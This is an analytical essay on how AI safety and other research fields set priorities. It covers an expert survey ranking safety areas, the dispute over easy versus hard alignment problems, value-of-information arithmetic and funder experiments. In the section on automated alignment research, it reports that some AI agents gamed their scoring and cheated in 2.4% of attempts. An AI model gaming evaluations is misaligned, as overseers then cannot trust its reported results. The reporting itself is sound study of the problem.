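O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical AI safety. They ran the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, between December 2024 and March 2025. They had divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers. Those who took part picked the categories they knew and marked their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

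- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: an additional $10 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

The researchers averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. These are the top five and bottom three of the 76 areas they ranked:

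| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing models for deception, scheming, persuasiveness and awareness of their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
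| 4 | Monitoring AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why very large models still perform well on new data (double descent) | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training algorithms tend to favour | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | How training reduces a model's errors, and the geometry behind it | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

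Tests and monitoring dominate the top of the list, and the bottom three are all branches of machine-learning theory.

The other 29 areas, more than a quarter of the original list, have no rank because two or fewer experts rated their importance or their tractability. These gaps result from who answered, and they include every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research and ways to stop AI from concentrating power are also unranked. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. The panel ranked risks rather than research areas, and research may be able to do little about a severe risk, but the result is a good reason not to treat a missing rank as a low one.

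*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists from several countries, sorts research into three types: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. O'Brien and colleagues list it among the overviews that do not attempt an explicit ranking. An estimator can use an unranked overview like this to look for omissions, but not to calculate a recovery rate.

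### How firm the order is

The survey's ranking is weak evidence about any single area. The median ranked area had six importance ratings, and 29 of the 76 had only three or four. The top-ranked area had three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one of those experts had answered 3, it would have come sixth.

O'Brien and colleagues also published how much the ratings varied for the areas with the most and the least agreement. Monitoring of AI agents had nine raters who mostly agreed, yet the 95% interval for its promise score runs from about 17 to 22.5, which covers every place from 1st to 16th. Twelve people rated "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", and they disagreed strongly. Its interval stretches from 11th place to 71st. (Both intervals treat errors in the two ratings as independent.)

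The promise scores do not show how much the areas differ in value, because a five-point scale of agreement cannot record that one area is worth a hundred times as much as another. The logarithms of the 76 scores have a standard deviation (σ) of about 0.3. If the scores were values, a funder who picked eight areas at random would recover 70% of what the top eight offer, and ranking would hardly matter. If each step on either scale instead stood for a threefold difference in value, σ would be about 1.1, though the order of the areas would change little. The estimate of σ therefore has to come from other fields, where the central range was 1 to 1.5.

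Accuracy is also hard to establish. In TASTE, the test of research judgement described earlier, AI safety researchers agreed so little before discussion that a single researcher's ρ was probably at most about 0.3.

### Where the effort goes

Two recent counts show roughly what the field works on. The first covers three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and mid-2026. Over that period, safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. The second count, from September 2025, covers about 620 full-time staff at organisations that do technical safety work. The table shows both counts alongside the survey.

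| Kind of work | Ranks of matching survey areas | Share of papers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 13, 27, 50, 55, 60 | 28% | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 65 | 13% | No category |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 32, 39, 47, 63 | 7% | No category |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2% | 16% |
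| Interactions between several AI agents | 7, 8, 11 | 2% | 2% |
| Control (limiting what an untrusted model can do) | 15 | 0.4% | 2% |
| Theory of agents and decisions | 53, 59 | 1% | 1% |

The paper count and the staff count differ by a factor of about seven on evaluations. Much safety work appears in reports and blog posts that never go to a conference, and three organisations that specialise in evaluations employ about 100 of the 620 staff. Someone with only the paper count would conclude that the field neglects the work its experts rate highest, although by staff count evaluations are one of its larger activities.

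The staff figures also have problems. The tally puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 safety staff it lists at the AI company Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. It also misses people at universities or companies whose safety work isn't labelled as such. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18.

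The categories also don't match the list for interpretability, where a match matters most. Interpretability is the largest category in the paper count, at 28%, and spans survey areas ranked from 13th to 60th. If most of these papers check and apply interpretability methods, the experts would largely approve, but if most map individual features and circuits, they would not. About 500 people also work on AI governance and other non-technical safety, which the survey deliberately left out.

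Control and interactions between agents are the areas most likely to be underfunded, since both rank in the top 15 and are small by both counts. But both are fairly new, and totals since 2019 make new areas look smaller than they now are. These data are not enough to calculate the loss for the field as a whole.

### The dispute over the order

The survey also doesn't show whether the experts' own order of priorities is badly wrong. In December 2024, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that it is. (*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) He wrote that the field mostly rewards work on "problems which are easy, rather than problems which are plausible bottlenecks" to human survival.

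His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its supervisors cannot check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and switches topics. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. He soon has small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Nobody can easily measure whether Bob's work helps humanity survive, but anyone can see that he is producing something, so over time the field fills with people like him.

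Wentworth adds a second mechanism, which he calls flinching away. A researcher glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and returns to an easier version with a ready justification for doing so. He thinks people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc are more likely to see how to begin, and he proposes recruiting them into a community mostly separate from the existing field.

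The researchers Wentworth describes do not know the payoff of their work, unlike participants in the streetlight experiment described earlier, who crowded onto a middling option whose payoff they knew. These researchers respond to signs of progress, and if easy problems show progress but matter less, the field's choices could be worse than random.

In his essay, he assumes that most researchers work on the wrong problems, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and explains why it happens. He also grants that, under the selection model, the easy problems might happen to be the right ones. He bases his claim about physicists on his own experience of who seems to make progress.

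The survey gives his example some support. The experts rated eliciting latent knowledge as slightly more important than debate (4.25 against 4.10) but less tractable (3.25 against 3.50), which put it seven places lower. The survey defined tractability as measurable advances within two years, so the score includes the preference he objects to. With eight and ten raters, though, differences this small could easily be chance. The experts also gave embedded agency, a theoretical problem about agents that are part of the world they reason about, only 3.55 for importance, so they disagree with the theorists about importance as well as feasibility. Wentworth could reply that the experts are the people who remained after the selection process he describes, and a survey of the same field can't rule that out.

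The case for working on current AI systems dates back to at least 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, defended the study of practical problems in existing machine-learning systems as "likely to be robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks". Defenders of this work stress the feedback it provides. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives three reasons for choosing failures that appear in today's models: benchmarks can show whether a fix worked, the shortage of researchers' time is slowing progress, and an automated researcher is less likely to mislead people when a test decides the outcome.

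Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues that work on a measurable problem can lead to progress on unmeasurable ones. Its researchers chose to study how a weak model can train a stronger one. Better methods for that might later help train AI systems to judge research that has no clear measure of success. If so, the work is like the upstream sectors in Liu and Ma's model, where most of the value lies in what those sectors make possible later.

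Wentworth had already listed this hope, that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problems, among the common rationalisations, so the two sides disagree about whether AI can be trusted to help with the hard part. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives reasons for doubt. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to study stand-ins such as honesty tests and then judge what the results imply. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements, and training an AI system on human approval would teach it to make errors that people miss. This weakens the plan of handing the hard problems to AI, but it is not an argument for Wentworth's priorities. Bowkis and colleagues want more work on scalable oversight, which includes debate, and on how training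 generalises to tasks that people cannot check.

The evidence since 2024 has clarified the disagreement without settling it. Work on current systems has produced measurable improvements, and Wentworth never denied that it could. Neither side has a way to measure how much those improvements reduce the risk from much more capable systems.

### Two views of one allocation

To see how much this disagreement changes the estimated loss, suppose the field puts 0.70 of its effort into fixing failures in current models, 0.25 into developing methods meant to carry over to stronger ones, and 0.05 into theoretical work on the hardest problems. These shares and the weights that follow are invented, although the small theoretical share resembles the counts above.

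On the first view, which favours current systems, the three kinds deserve weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On the second, which is closer to Wentworth's, they deserve 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With logarithmic returns, the budget equivalent is e^(−D), where D is the relative entropy used earlier:

- First view: D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.70) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.03, so the budget equivalent is 97%.
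- Second view: D = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.70) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.05) ≈ 1.61, so the budget equivalent is 20%.

The field is almost perfectly organised under one calculation and wastes four fifths of its money under the other. Both calculations use the same split of spending, so better spending data would not narrow this range.

Changing the returns curve matters much less. If benefits grew with the square root of effort and the ideal shares stayed the same, the two figures would be 99% and 46%. With the steepest curve considered earlier, −1/x, they would be 93% and 10%. The loss is small under the first view and large under the second whichever curve is used, so the estimate depends mainly on the disagreement about weights.

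A funder who cannot decide between the views can average their weights, counting each view in proportion to how probable the funder thinks it is. If returns are logarithmic, this average is the best split, provided that a given proportional increase in all effort has the same value under both views.

| Split of effort | Best for someone who | Budget equivalent, first view | Budget equivalent, second view |
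|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | (present split) | 97% | 20% |
| 0.55, 0.29, 0.16 | is 90% sure of the first view | 98% | 45% |
| 0.35, 0.25, 0.40 | is undecided | 79% | 80% |

The middle row is better than the present split on both views, so the two camps could agree to it without resolving their disagreement. This is possible because the present split gives theory even less than would be best on the first view. The last row requires a compromise, because it reduces the first camp's budget equivalent by almost a fifth while quadrupling the second camp's. Anyone who gives the second view more than about a 13% chance of being right should prefer the last row to the first.

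The calculation assumes that money can buy each kind of work. If Wentworth is right that few people can make progress on the hardest problems, raising the share spent on those problems from 5% to 40% in a year would mostly fund people who can't make progress on them. A smaller increase, with money for training or recruitment, would then achieve more than the table implies.

### Working against a deadline

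Unlike most fields, AI safety may not be able to return later to a problem it has neglected. When O'Brien and colleagues published their survey in May 2025, heads of leading AI companies were suggesting that AI could match people across a wide range of work within two to five years. If safety research has to be ready before such systems arrive, it has a deadline, though nobody knows the date.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why AI safety research might not be able to correct a mistake in time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, and physics gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Physics recovered because experiments eventually exposed the mistake. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, a developer may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the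 error.

In the invented example, suppose the second view is correct and the field learns this after four years of the present split. The field puts in the same effort every year, and only the total effort spent on each kind of work by the deadline matters.

| Time until the deadline | Budget equivalent if the field corrects itself after four years |
|---|---|
| 40 years | 100% |
| 10 years | 91% |
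| 5 years | 56% |

The field can make up the shortfall completely if it has 40 years in total, because no target has yet received more than its ideal total. If it has five, only one year is left, and the field can make up only part of it.

A deadline also changes which order is correct, and tends to favour the first view. A theoretical programme that needs ten years is worth nothing if the deadline comes in five. If the deadline is equally likely to come in five years or in twenty, the programme keeps half its value, while work that produces results in two years keeps all of it. A short deadline therefore increases the loss from choosing the wrong order, but it also lowers the value of the slow work that critics say the field neglects.

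### When machines run the experiments

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on AI agents that did alignment research with little human help. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and sharing their scores. The top method for every failure also improved the model's performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

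The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people experienced in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people earned $150.

The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the people 20%, but the people's figure is an average over six proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The $4 also excludes the cost of the computers that trained the models. In Anthropic's earlier study, published in April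 2026, the total including training was $22 per agent-hour, still far below a researcher's pay.

If machines make experiments this cheap, choosing what to work on may become a larger part of what people contribute. The August study fits that idea, since people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and the agents did nearly everything else. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Human judgement about methods seemed to add little, but the choice of benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimised for a single benchmark found nothing that generalised.

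*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a harder test, in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but, according to those papers' authors, made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors may have judged a rival attempt harshly. Still, the result suggests that agents can carry out experiments before they can tell which ones would answer an open question.

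However, Anthropic suggests that a high volume of experiments might make up for a lack of taste, and the arithmetic supports this where a reliable score exists. With σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, a field that can try 1% of its ideas recovers 15% of the achievable value, and one that can try 30% recovers 56%. When a field can test more of its ideas for solving a given problem, ranking them matters less.

Machines that make some research cheaper do not obviously make it more important to rank the problems. Under logarithmic returns, making one kind of work cheaper changes neither the ideal budget shares nor the proportional loss from missing them. Money should move towards the work machines cannot do only if returns diminish faster than that. The two views would disagree about how much the machines help. Suppose the first kind of work in the invented example became 37 times cheaper, the ratio of $150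 to $4. This would be worth as much as multiplying the whole budget by almost nine on the first view, and as much as increasing it by about 44% on the second.

Checking results may also be the scarce skill. In the April study, nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some agents also gamed the scoring. In August, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of attempts. Execution may also become much slower, because some failures might appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

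There is good evidence that execution now takes little effort for failures that researchers can already measure. It is plausible that the choice of target now matters more as a result, but nobody has tested this directly. Bowkis and colleagues include dividing resources between research directions among the tasks where people's judgment is poor and hard to check. They expect that, as automation advances, agents will propose the directions and human researchers will act more like a funding body, judging finished work and deciding what to fund next.

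## Deciding what better priorities are worth and how to change course

Making a better priority list takes money and time that could have gone into research. Whether the list is worth making depends on how much it changes what the field does.

### The value of information

The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Suppose a field can spend next year's budget on either A or B. A will yield 50. B has a 40% chance of yielding 100 and otherwise yields nothing, so its expected value is 40 and the field should choose A.

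If the field could find out beforehand whether B would succeed, it would choose B in the 40% of cases where it does and A in the rest. Its average yield would be 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. The increase of 20 is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). In general,

EVPI = E[max V(d, θ)] − max E[V(d, θ)]

where d is the option, θ stands for the unknown facts, V is the value obtained, and E is an average over everything θ might be. In the first term the field learns θ and then picks the best option, and in the second it has to pick before it knows.

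Real studies leave some doubt. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the gain from seeing a study's result, x, before choosing:

EVSI = E[max E(V(d, θ) | x)] − max E[V(d, θ)]

Suppose a pilot study of B gives the right answer 80% of the time. A positive result, which occurs in 44% of cases, raises B's chance of success to 73%, so the field switches to B. A negative result lowers that chance to 14%, so the field stays with A. The average yield is 0.44 × 72.7 + 0.56 × 50 = 60, so the pilot is worth 10.

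A pilot that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing. A positive result would raise B's chance of success to 50%, making it only as good as A, so the field would do just as well without the pilot. The more accurate pilot is also worthless if the field starts out nearly sure about B. If B's initial chance is 10%, even a positive result leaves A ahead, and if it is 90%, even a negative result leaves B ahead. *Rounding up the usual suspects*, a paper on epidemiology, similarly argues that studies are often most useful when their hypotheses have a moderate chance of being true.

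Information about a field's priorities has decision value only if it could change which targets get funded or how much they get. If the best target already gets all the money it can use, learning that it is twice as good as anyone thought would not change its funding.

Analysts can also estimate the value of resolving one uncertainty at a time. *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests* does this for tests that detect acute kidney injury. Perfect information about whether to use NephroCheck would be worth £11.62 per patient, or about £66 million over ten years. Information about the baseline probabilities of outcomes would be worth £19 million, and information about costs £9 million. Better data on patients' quality of life would be worth £0, because no plausible answer would change the decision. These values need not add up to the total, since resolving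 two uncertainties together may change a decision that resolving either one alone would not.

### How much to pay for a better ranking

In the field used for the earlier examples, with σ = 1.5 and money for a tenth of its targets, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the benefit from a given budget by 37%. Suppose the field spends a share c of its budget on the new ranking, and its output is proportional to the money left. It comes out ahead if

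(1 − c) × 1.37 > 1

so it can pay up to 27% of its budget. In general, the limit is 1 − 1/g, where g is the benefit under the new ranking divided by the benefit under the old one. For a perfect ranking, g is one divided by the recovery rate, so the limit is the misordering cost itself, which is 49% here.

The limit rises if extra money brings less than proportional benefits. A field with a smaller budget can drop its lowest-ranked targets, so it loses less than a proportional share of its output. By the recovery formula, this field could get as much from funding 5.7% of its targets with ρ = 0.7 as it got from funding 10% with ρ = 0.5, so it could spend up to 43% of its budget on the ranking.

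But diminishing returns within each target also reduce what a better ranking adds, because the field can spread its money. With logarithmic returns, and shares that follow the noise-adjusted estimates, the limit is

1 − exp(−(ρ₂² − ρ₁²)σ²/2)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the old and new accuracies. For this field, that is 24%.

Researchers may also ignore the new ranking. The table gives the largest share of the whole field's budget worth spending on the new ranking when some programmes follow it and the others keep the old one.

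| Share of the field that follows the new ranking | Output proportional to money left | Field drops its lowest-ranked targets | Logarithmic returns, money spread over all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 43% | 24% |
| 50% | 16% | 25% | 13% |
| 25% | 9% | 13% | 7% |
| 10% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The number of people who follow the list therefore matters more than the shape of the returns. All these figures are break-even points, so a sensible budget for prioritisation is well below them.

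Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 is also ambitious, since realised values typically seem to be 0.2 to 0.3. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise output by 24% and justify spending up to 20% of the budget to get there. In that range, each 0.01 increase in ρ is worth about 2% of the budget, if output is proportional to money.

Some improvements should cost far less than these limits. In the earlier calculation, averaging five assessors' scores instead of relying on one raised ρ from 0.31 to 0.58. That change would raise output by up to 64%, and four more opinions per target cost little compared with most research projects.

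### What happened when health funders tried it

The best-documented attempts come from medicine. In *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004) tested value-of-information analysis in the UK's Health Technology Assessment programme, which funds studies of treatments for the National Health Service. Panels of experts chose the programme's topics with the help of short written summaries. The pilot added formal analyses of three topics: chest physiotherapy for asthma and chronic lung disease, screening for the eye disease macular degeneration, and long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections.

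For each decision, the researchers built a model of the treatment options and gave every uncertain input a probability distribution. They then ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and calculated the EVPI from the results. The EVPI is the most that further research could be worth, so they used it as a first hurdle. A study must cost less than the EVPI to have a chance of paying for itself.

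The antibiotics analysis shows how specific the advice can be. For three groups of girls, perfect information was worth between about £540,000 and £690,000 per group, which might not cover the cost of a trial. For boys it was worth less. The most valuable thing to learn was how well the antibiotics worked compared with one another, especially in the long run. Claxton and colleagues concluded that another trial with six months of follow-up was unlikely to be worthwhile, but that one with longer follow-up might be.

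Each analysis took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks. The programme produced 45 topic summaries a year, so analysing all of them would have required about 270 weeks of work a year, enough to occupy five to six full-time researchers. Claxton and colleagues doubted that the UK had enough trained people, since other health bodies wanted the same skills.

The modelling had little effect on decisions. Of 21 panel members, nine gave the lowest possible score when asked how much the model had contributed to their decision, although eight thought such modelling could help in future. Staff said the analysis had contributed to one panel's change of decision, but suspected that the panel had simply thought harder about the question. *Using Value of Information Analysis to Prioritise Health Research*, a 2006 review by Claxton and Mark Sculpher, drew lessons from the UK pilots.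 According to Carlson and colleagues, the review found that committees considered the results "interesting and potentially useful" but did not change their decisions.

In a similar test at SWOG, a US network that conducts cancer trials, Carlson and colleagues made their own forecasts for nine trials and calculated the EVSI of each. Members of SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5 before and after seeing the estimates. The researchers also offered training in the method to about 200 SWOG members.

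Average scores changed for eight of the nine proposals, six of them in the direction of the estimate, but no decision to approve or reject a proposal changed. The trial with by far the highest estimate, $16.4 billion, had the worst score beforehand, and its score did not change.

A fixed budget would have made the new scores matter more. If SWOG could have taken forward only the four best-scored proposals, their combined estimated value would have been −$1.5 billion using the first scores and $2.0 billion using the second. The four proposals with the highest estimates total $21.9 billion. That comparison treats the estimates as accurate, so it is susceptible to the optimizer's curse, and most of the $21.9 billion comes from one trial. The committee also judged scientific merit and feasibility, which the estimates did not measure.

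Five of the nine trials had negative estimates, which looks odd because a decision-maker can always ignore information. Carlson and colleagues attribute this largely to the drugs' high prices. Their calculation apparently assumed that doctors would adopt a drug after a successful trial even if it cost more than its benefits were worth. Investigators objected that they had no control over drug prices, so the team added a second estimate that counted only the health benefits.

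After the test, 42% of the committee members surveyed supported adding the estimates to the review process, 17% opposed it, and the rest were neutral. Carlson and colleagues think the barriers are mainly cultural. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, also see no real practical obstacle, and note that agencies deciding which treatments to pay for have adopted the method much more readily than research funders have.

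I hesitate to blame culture alone, because the answers also depend on choices that a committee may reasonably dispute. Minelli and Baio point out that uncertainty about lost working time may be a top research priority for someone counting costs to society but irrelevant to someone counting only costs to the health service.

The method may be most useful for deciding when to stop doing more studies. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (2026) adds a value-of-information test to the guidance for researchers who study how best to run trials. The five existing criteria would rarely have led anyone to decide against another study, because the evidence was so thin.

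### The case for prioritisation research

Some people think that research on priorities deserves much more money. Paul Christiano argued this about charitable giving in an essay of 2013–14, which *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* summarises. If causes differ in value as much as he believes, and nobody should yet be confident which are best, progress in ranking them would be worth a lot. He expects progress because few people have tried, existing work suggests that the problem is hard but not hopeless, and people have eventually made headway on other difficult subjects. Even if the problem proved intractable, trying to solve it would reveal why.

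The arithmetic behind such a case is simple. Suppose a funder has a budget m and spends c of it looking for an option n times as good as the best one it knows, with a chance p of finding it. If the search fails, the funder spends the rest on the old option. The search pays if

p(n − 1) > c ÷ (m − c)

If a funder has an even chance of finding priorities that are 10% better, the expected gain is 5%, so it could spend up to 4.8% of its budget on the search.

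For comparison, *Doing Prioritization Better* counts about 39 researchers in early 2025 at GiveWell, which directed $439 million to charities in 2022. If each researcher costs an assumed $200,000 a year, GiveWell's research costs slightly less than 2% of the money it directs. The formula would seem to support more than doubling research spending.

That conclusion depends on several doubtful assumptions. The formula assumes that the whole budget can move to the new option. If that option can absorb only a tenth of the money, the limit falls from 4.8% to 0.5%. The formula also assumes that the funder can recognise a better option, but some apparent improvements will be errors in the estimates. It also compares all the research with none, whereas a funder that already does research needs to know what the next researcher would add.

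Christiano's claim that few people have tried is now only partly true. "Doing Prioritization Better" examined ten organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It counted the equivalent of about 222 full-time staff working on prioritisation. About 89% of them ranked options within one cause, such as global health, 9% compared causes, and 2% compared specific projects across causes.

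These categories are broad enough that the count includes all 32 full-time equivalents at GovAI, an AI governance group, although much of their work is ordinary research on AI risks. One institute accounts for 15.8 of the 19.5 full-time equivalents comparing causes. The count therefore supports the narrower claim that few people compare causes.

Christiano's case may be weakest on whether anyone will act on the results. "The case of the missing cause prioritisation research" observes that a large funder can act on its own research, whereas a new organisation must persuade someone else to move money. Its example is Let's Fund, which produced useful research but struggled to show that it had redirected any donations. By the table's calculation, if a list guides only 1% of a field's money, even an improvement equivalent to raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 could justify spending at most 0.4% of the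 field's budget. The post suggests starting the research only after a large funder has committed to using it.

### The cost of moving researchers

A field that adopts a new list of targets still needs people to work on them. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how scientists respond when the NIH sets aside roughly $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. To isolate the effect of the money, he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget.

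Applicants who won the grants published more than those who didn't, and their papers were closer to the NIH's chosen topics. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers also estimated how much money it takes to make scientists change what they study. He combined data on the money on offer in each competition, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic, and whether the scientist applied. Someone whose work is far from the topic has to change more, so the decision to apply shows how that person weighs a possible grant against the effort of changing. For a 30% change in direction, which is common in his data, a scientist would expect about $4 million, more than any of the common types of NIH grant pays.

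The $4 million isn't all a loss to society, because the scientist would spend it on research. In the survey that Bertolotti and colleagues used, the median professor valued a dollar of funding as much as 10 cents of salary. At that rate, a $4 million grant would be worth about $400,000 in salary to the scientist, and probably less, since the last dollars of such a large grant are likely to matter less than the first. But a funder with a fixed budget still has to find the full $4 million.

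Extra payments of this kind can cancel the benefit of a better list. Suppose a new ranking would raise a field's output by 37% before any moving costs. If a share s of the research has to move, and moving it adds a fraction k to its price, the reordering pays only if

s × k < 0.37

If scientists who already work on a target would do a project for a hypothetical $2 million and newcomers want $4 million, then k is 1, and reordering is worthwhile only if less than 37% of the research has to move. This limit is too strict if the extra money also buys useful research.

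Retraining costs time as well. Suppose a researcher has T working years left and would spend L of them learning the new area, producing nothing in the meantime. Afterwards they would produce g times as much value a year as they do now. Moving pays if

L ÷ T < 1 − 1/g

This is the same limit as for the cost of a ranking. With g = 1.37, a researcher with 20 years left could spend up to 5.4 years retraining. The limit falls to about 16 months if the researcher will go back to the old subject after five years, as Myers's results suggest many do, or has a deadline five years away.

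### Changing course when the list may be wrong

Redirecting only new entrants avoids most of these costs, because they haven't yet specialised. Suppose 4% of a field's researchers leave each year and the same number join. If every newcomer goes to an area that now has 5% of the researchers, its share reaches 20% in just over four years. If only half of them do, it takes about ten. This slow pace gives the field time to notice if the list is wrong before many people have committed their careers to it. The main practical limit may be supervision, since a small area has few people who can train newcomers.

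Experienced researchers could change direction sooner if someone paid them to learn. Myers knows of no grant whose only purpose is to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders almost always expect grants to produce papers. A fellowship would pay directly for the time researchers spend retraining, and might cost less than a research grant large enough to compensate them for that time.

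Staged funding reduces the risk of choosing the wrong targets. The funder pays for a small first stage, which buys sample information, and continues only if the results are promising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each speculative target costs 10 units and has a 10% chance of yielding 100, while ordinary targets yield 2 per unit spent. Funding the speculative targets outright yields only 1 per unit. If the first stage takes 1 of the 10 units and its result is right 80% of the time, the funder continues with 26% of the targets and gets 2.4 per unit, more than ordinary targets yield. If the result is right only 70% of the time, the yield falls to 1.7 and the ordinary targets are better.

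Staging therefore works only if early results predict later ones. It also favours work that shows progress quickly, the bias Wentworth describes in AI safety. A funder can reduce this bias by judging the first stage on whether the researchers resolved a specific uncertainty, even if the answer was disappointing.

Reserving a share of the budget for unranked targets protects against omissions and against errors that all the assessors share. The loss in output is fairly small because, in a field with σ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.5 that funds a tenth of its targets, the lowest-ranked funded target is worth only about twice as much as a random one. If the field moves 5% of its budget from the bottom of the funded list to randomly chosen targets, it loses 1.7% of its output. Raising ρ from 0.50 to 0.51 would make up for that loss, and the random targets can help raise ρ because they show whether the list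 is doing better than chance. If Polanyi is right that nobody can foresee the value of research, the reserve reduces output by almost nothing.

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados offer a formula for such a reserve. Their rule spreads αB of a budget B widely for exploration and directs the remaining (1 − α)B to the people with the best records. Each researcher's share of the second part is proportional to s^γ, where s is a score for past performance. A larger γ concentrates the money on the highest scores.

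They also propose a lottery weighted by merit. Each researcher's chance in a draw is proportional to exp(ks), where s is their merit score out of 1 and k sets how much merit counts. With k = 0, everyone has an equal chance. With k = 1, someone who scores 0.9 is 1.5 times as likely to win as someone who scores 0.5, and with k = 5 they are 7.4 times as likely. Every winner gets a small seed grant, and the rest of the money goes to the winners according to their scores.

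When Sorzano and Pueche-Granados chose the settings that would have maximised later performance among the researchers in their data, the best exploration share was zero and the best lottery funded only five people. They attribute this concentration to heavy-tailed results that are partly predictable, and conclude that funders who want exploration must make it a separate goal.

That conclusion goes too far. In their calculation, doubling a researcher's grant always doubles the benefit, so giving nearly all the money to the best prospects produces the most benefit whether or not the results are heavy-tailed. They also consider only one round of funding, so what exploration reveals can't guide later grants. Exploration can be worthwhile when returns diminish or when the field will choose again later.

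A lottery doesn't produce a ranking, and this one used scores for people, so a funder would need to score targets instead. A lottery makes most sense near the funding line, where scores hardly distinguish proposals. For NIH grants, a draw between the 3rd and 20th percentiles would probably lose little, judging by Fang and colleagues' results. It would also make the results of funding easier to study, because it would create comparable winners and losers every year. Myers had to rely on accidents of the NIH's budget to find them.

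These methods work well together. A funder could direct new entrants to the top of the list, fund large uncertain projects in stages, hold back 5% for unranked targets, and draw lots among proposals it can't tell apart. When two camps disagree about the whole order, as in AI safety, the funder can average their weights to set how much each area gets, then use these methods to help decide how quickly to move the money.

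### Signs that a reordering is failing

Comparing results is a slow way to find out whether a new list is better. Suppose one list in the same field has a ρ of 0.5 and another has 0.7. A funder would need about 700 completed targets from each list to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in average results at the 5% significance level, because a few large successes dominate the averages. Comparing the logarithms of the results would take about 90 targets from each list, but this works only if every target produced something measurable.

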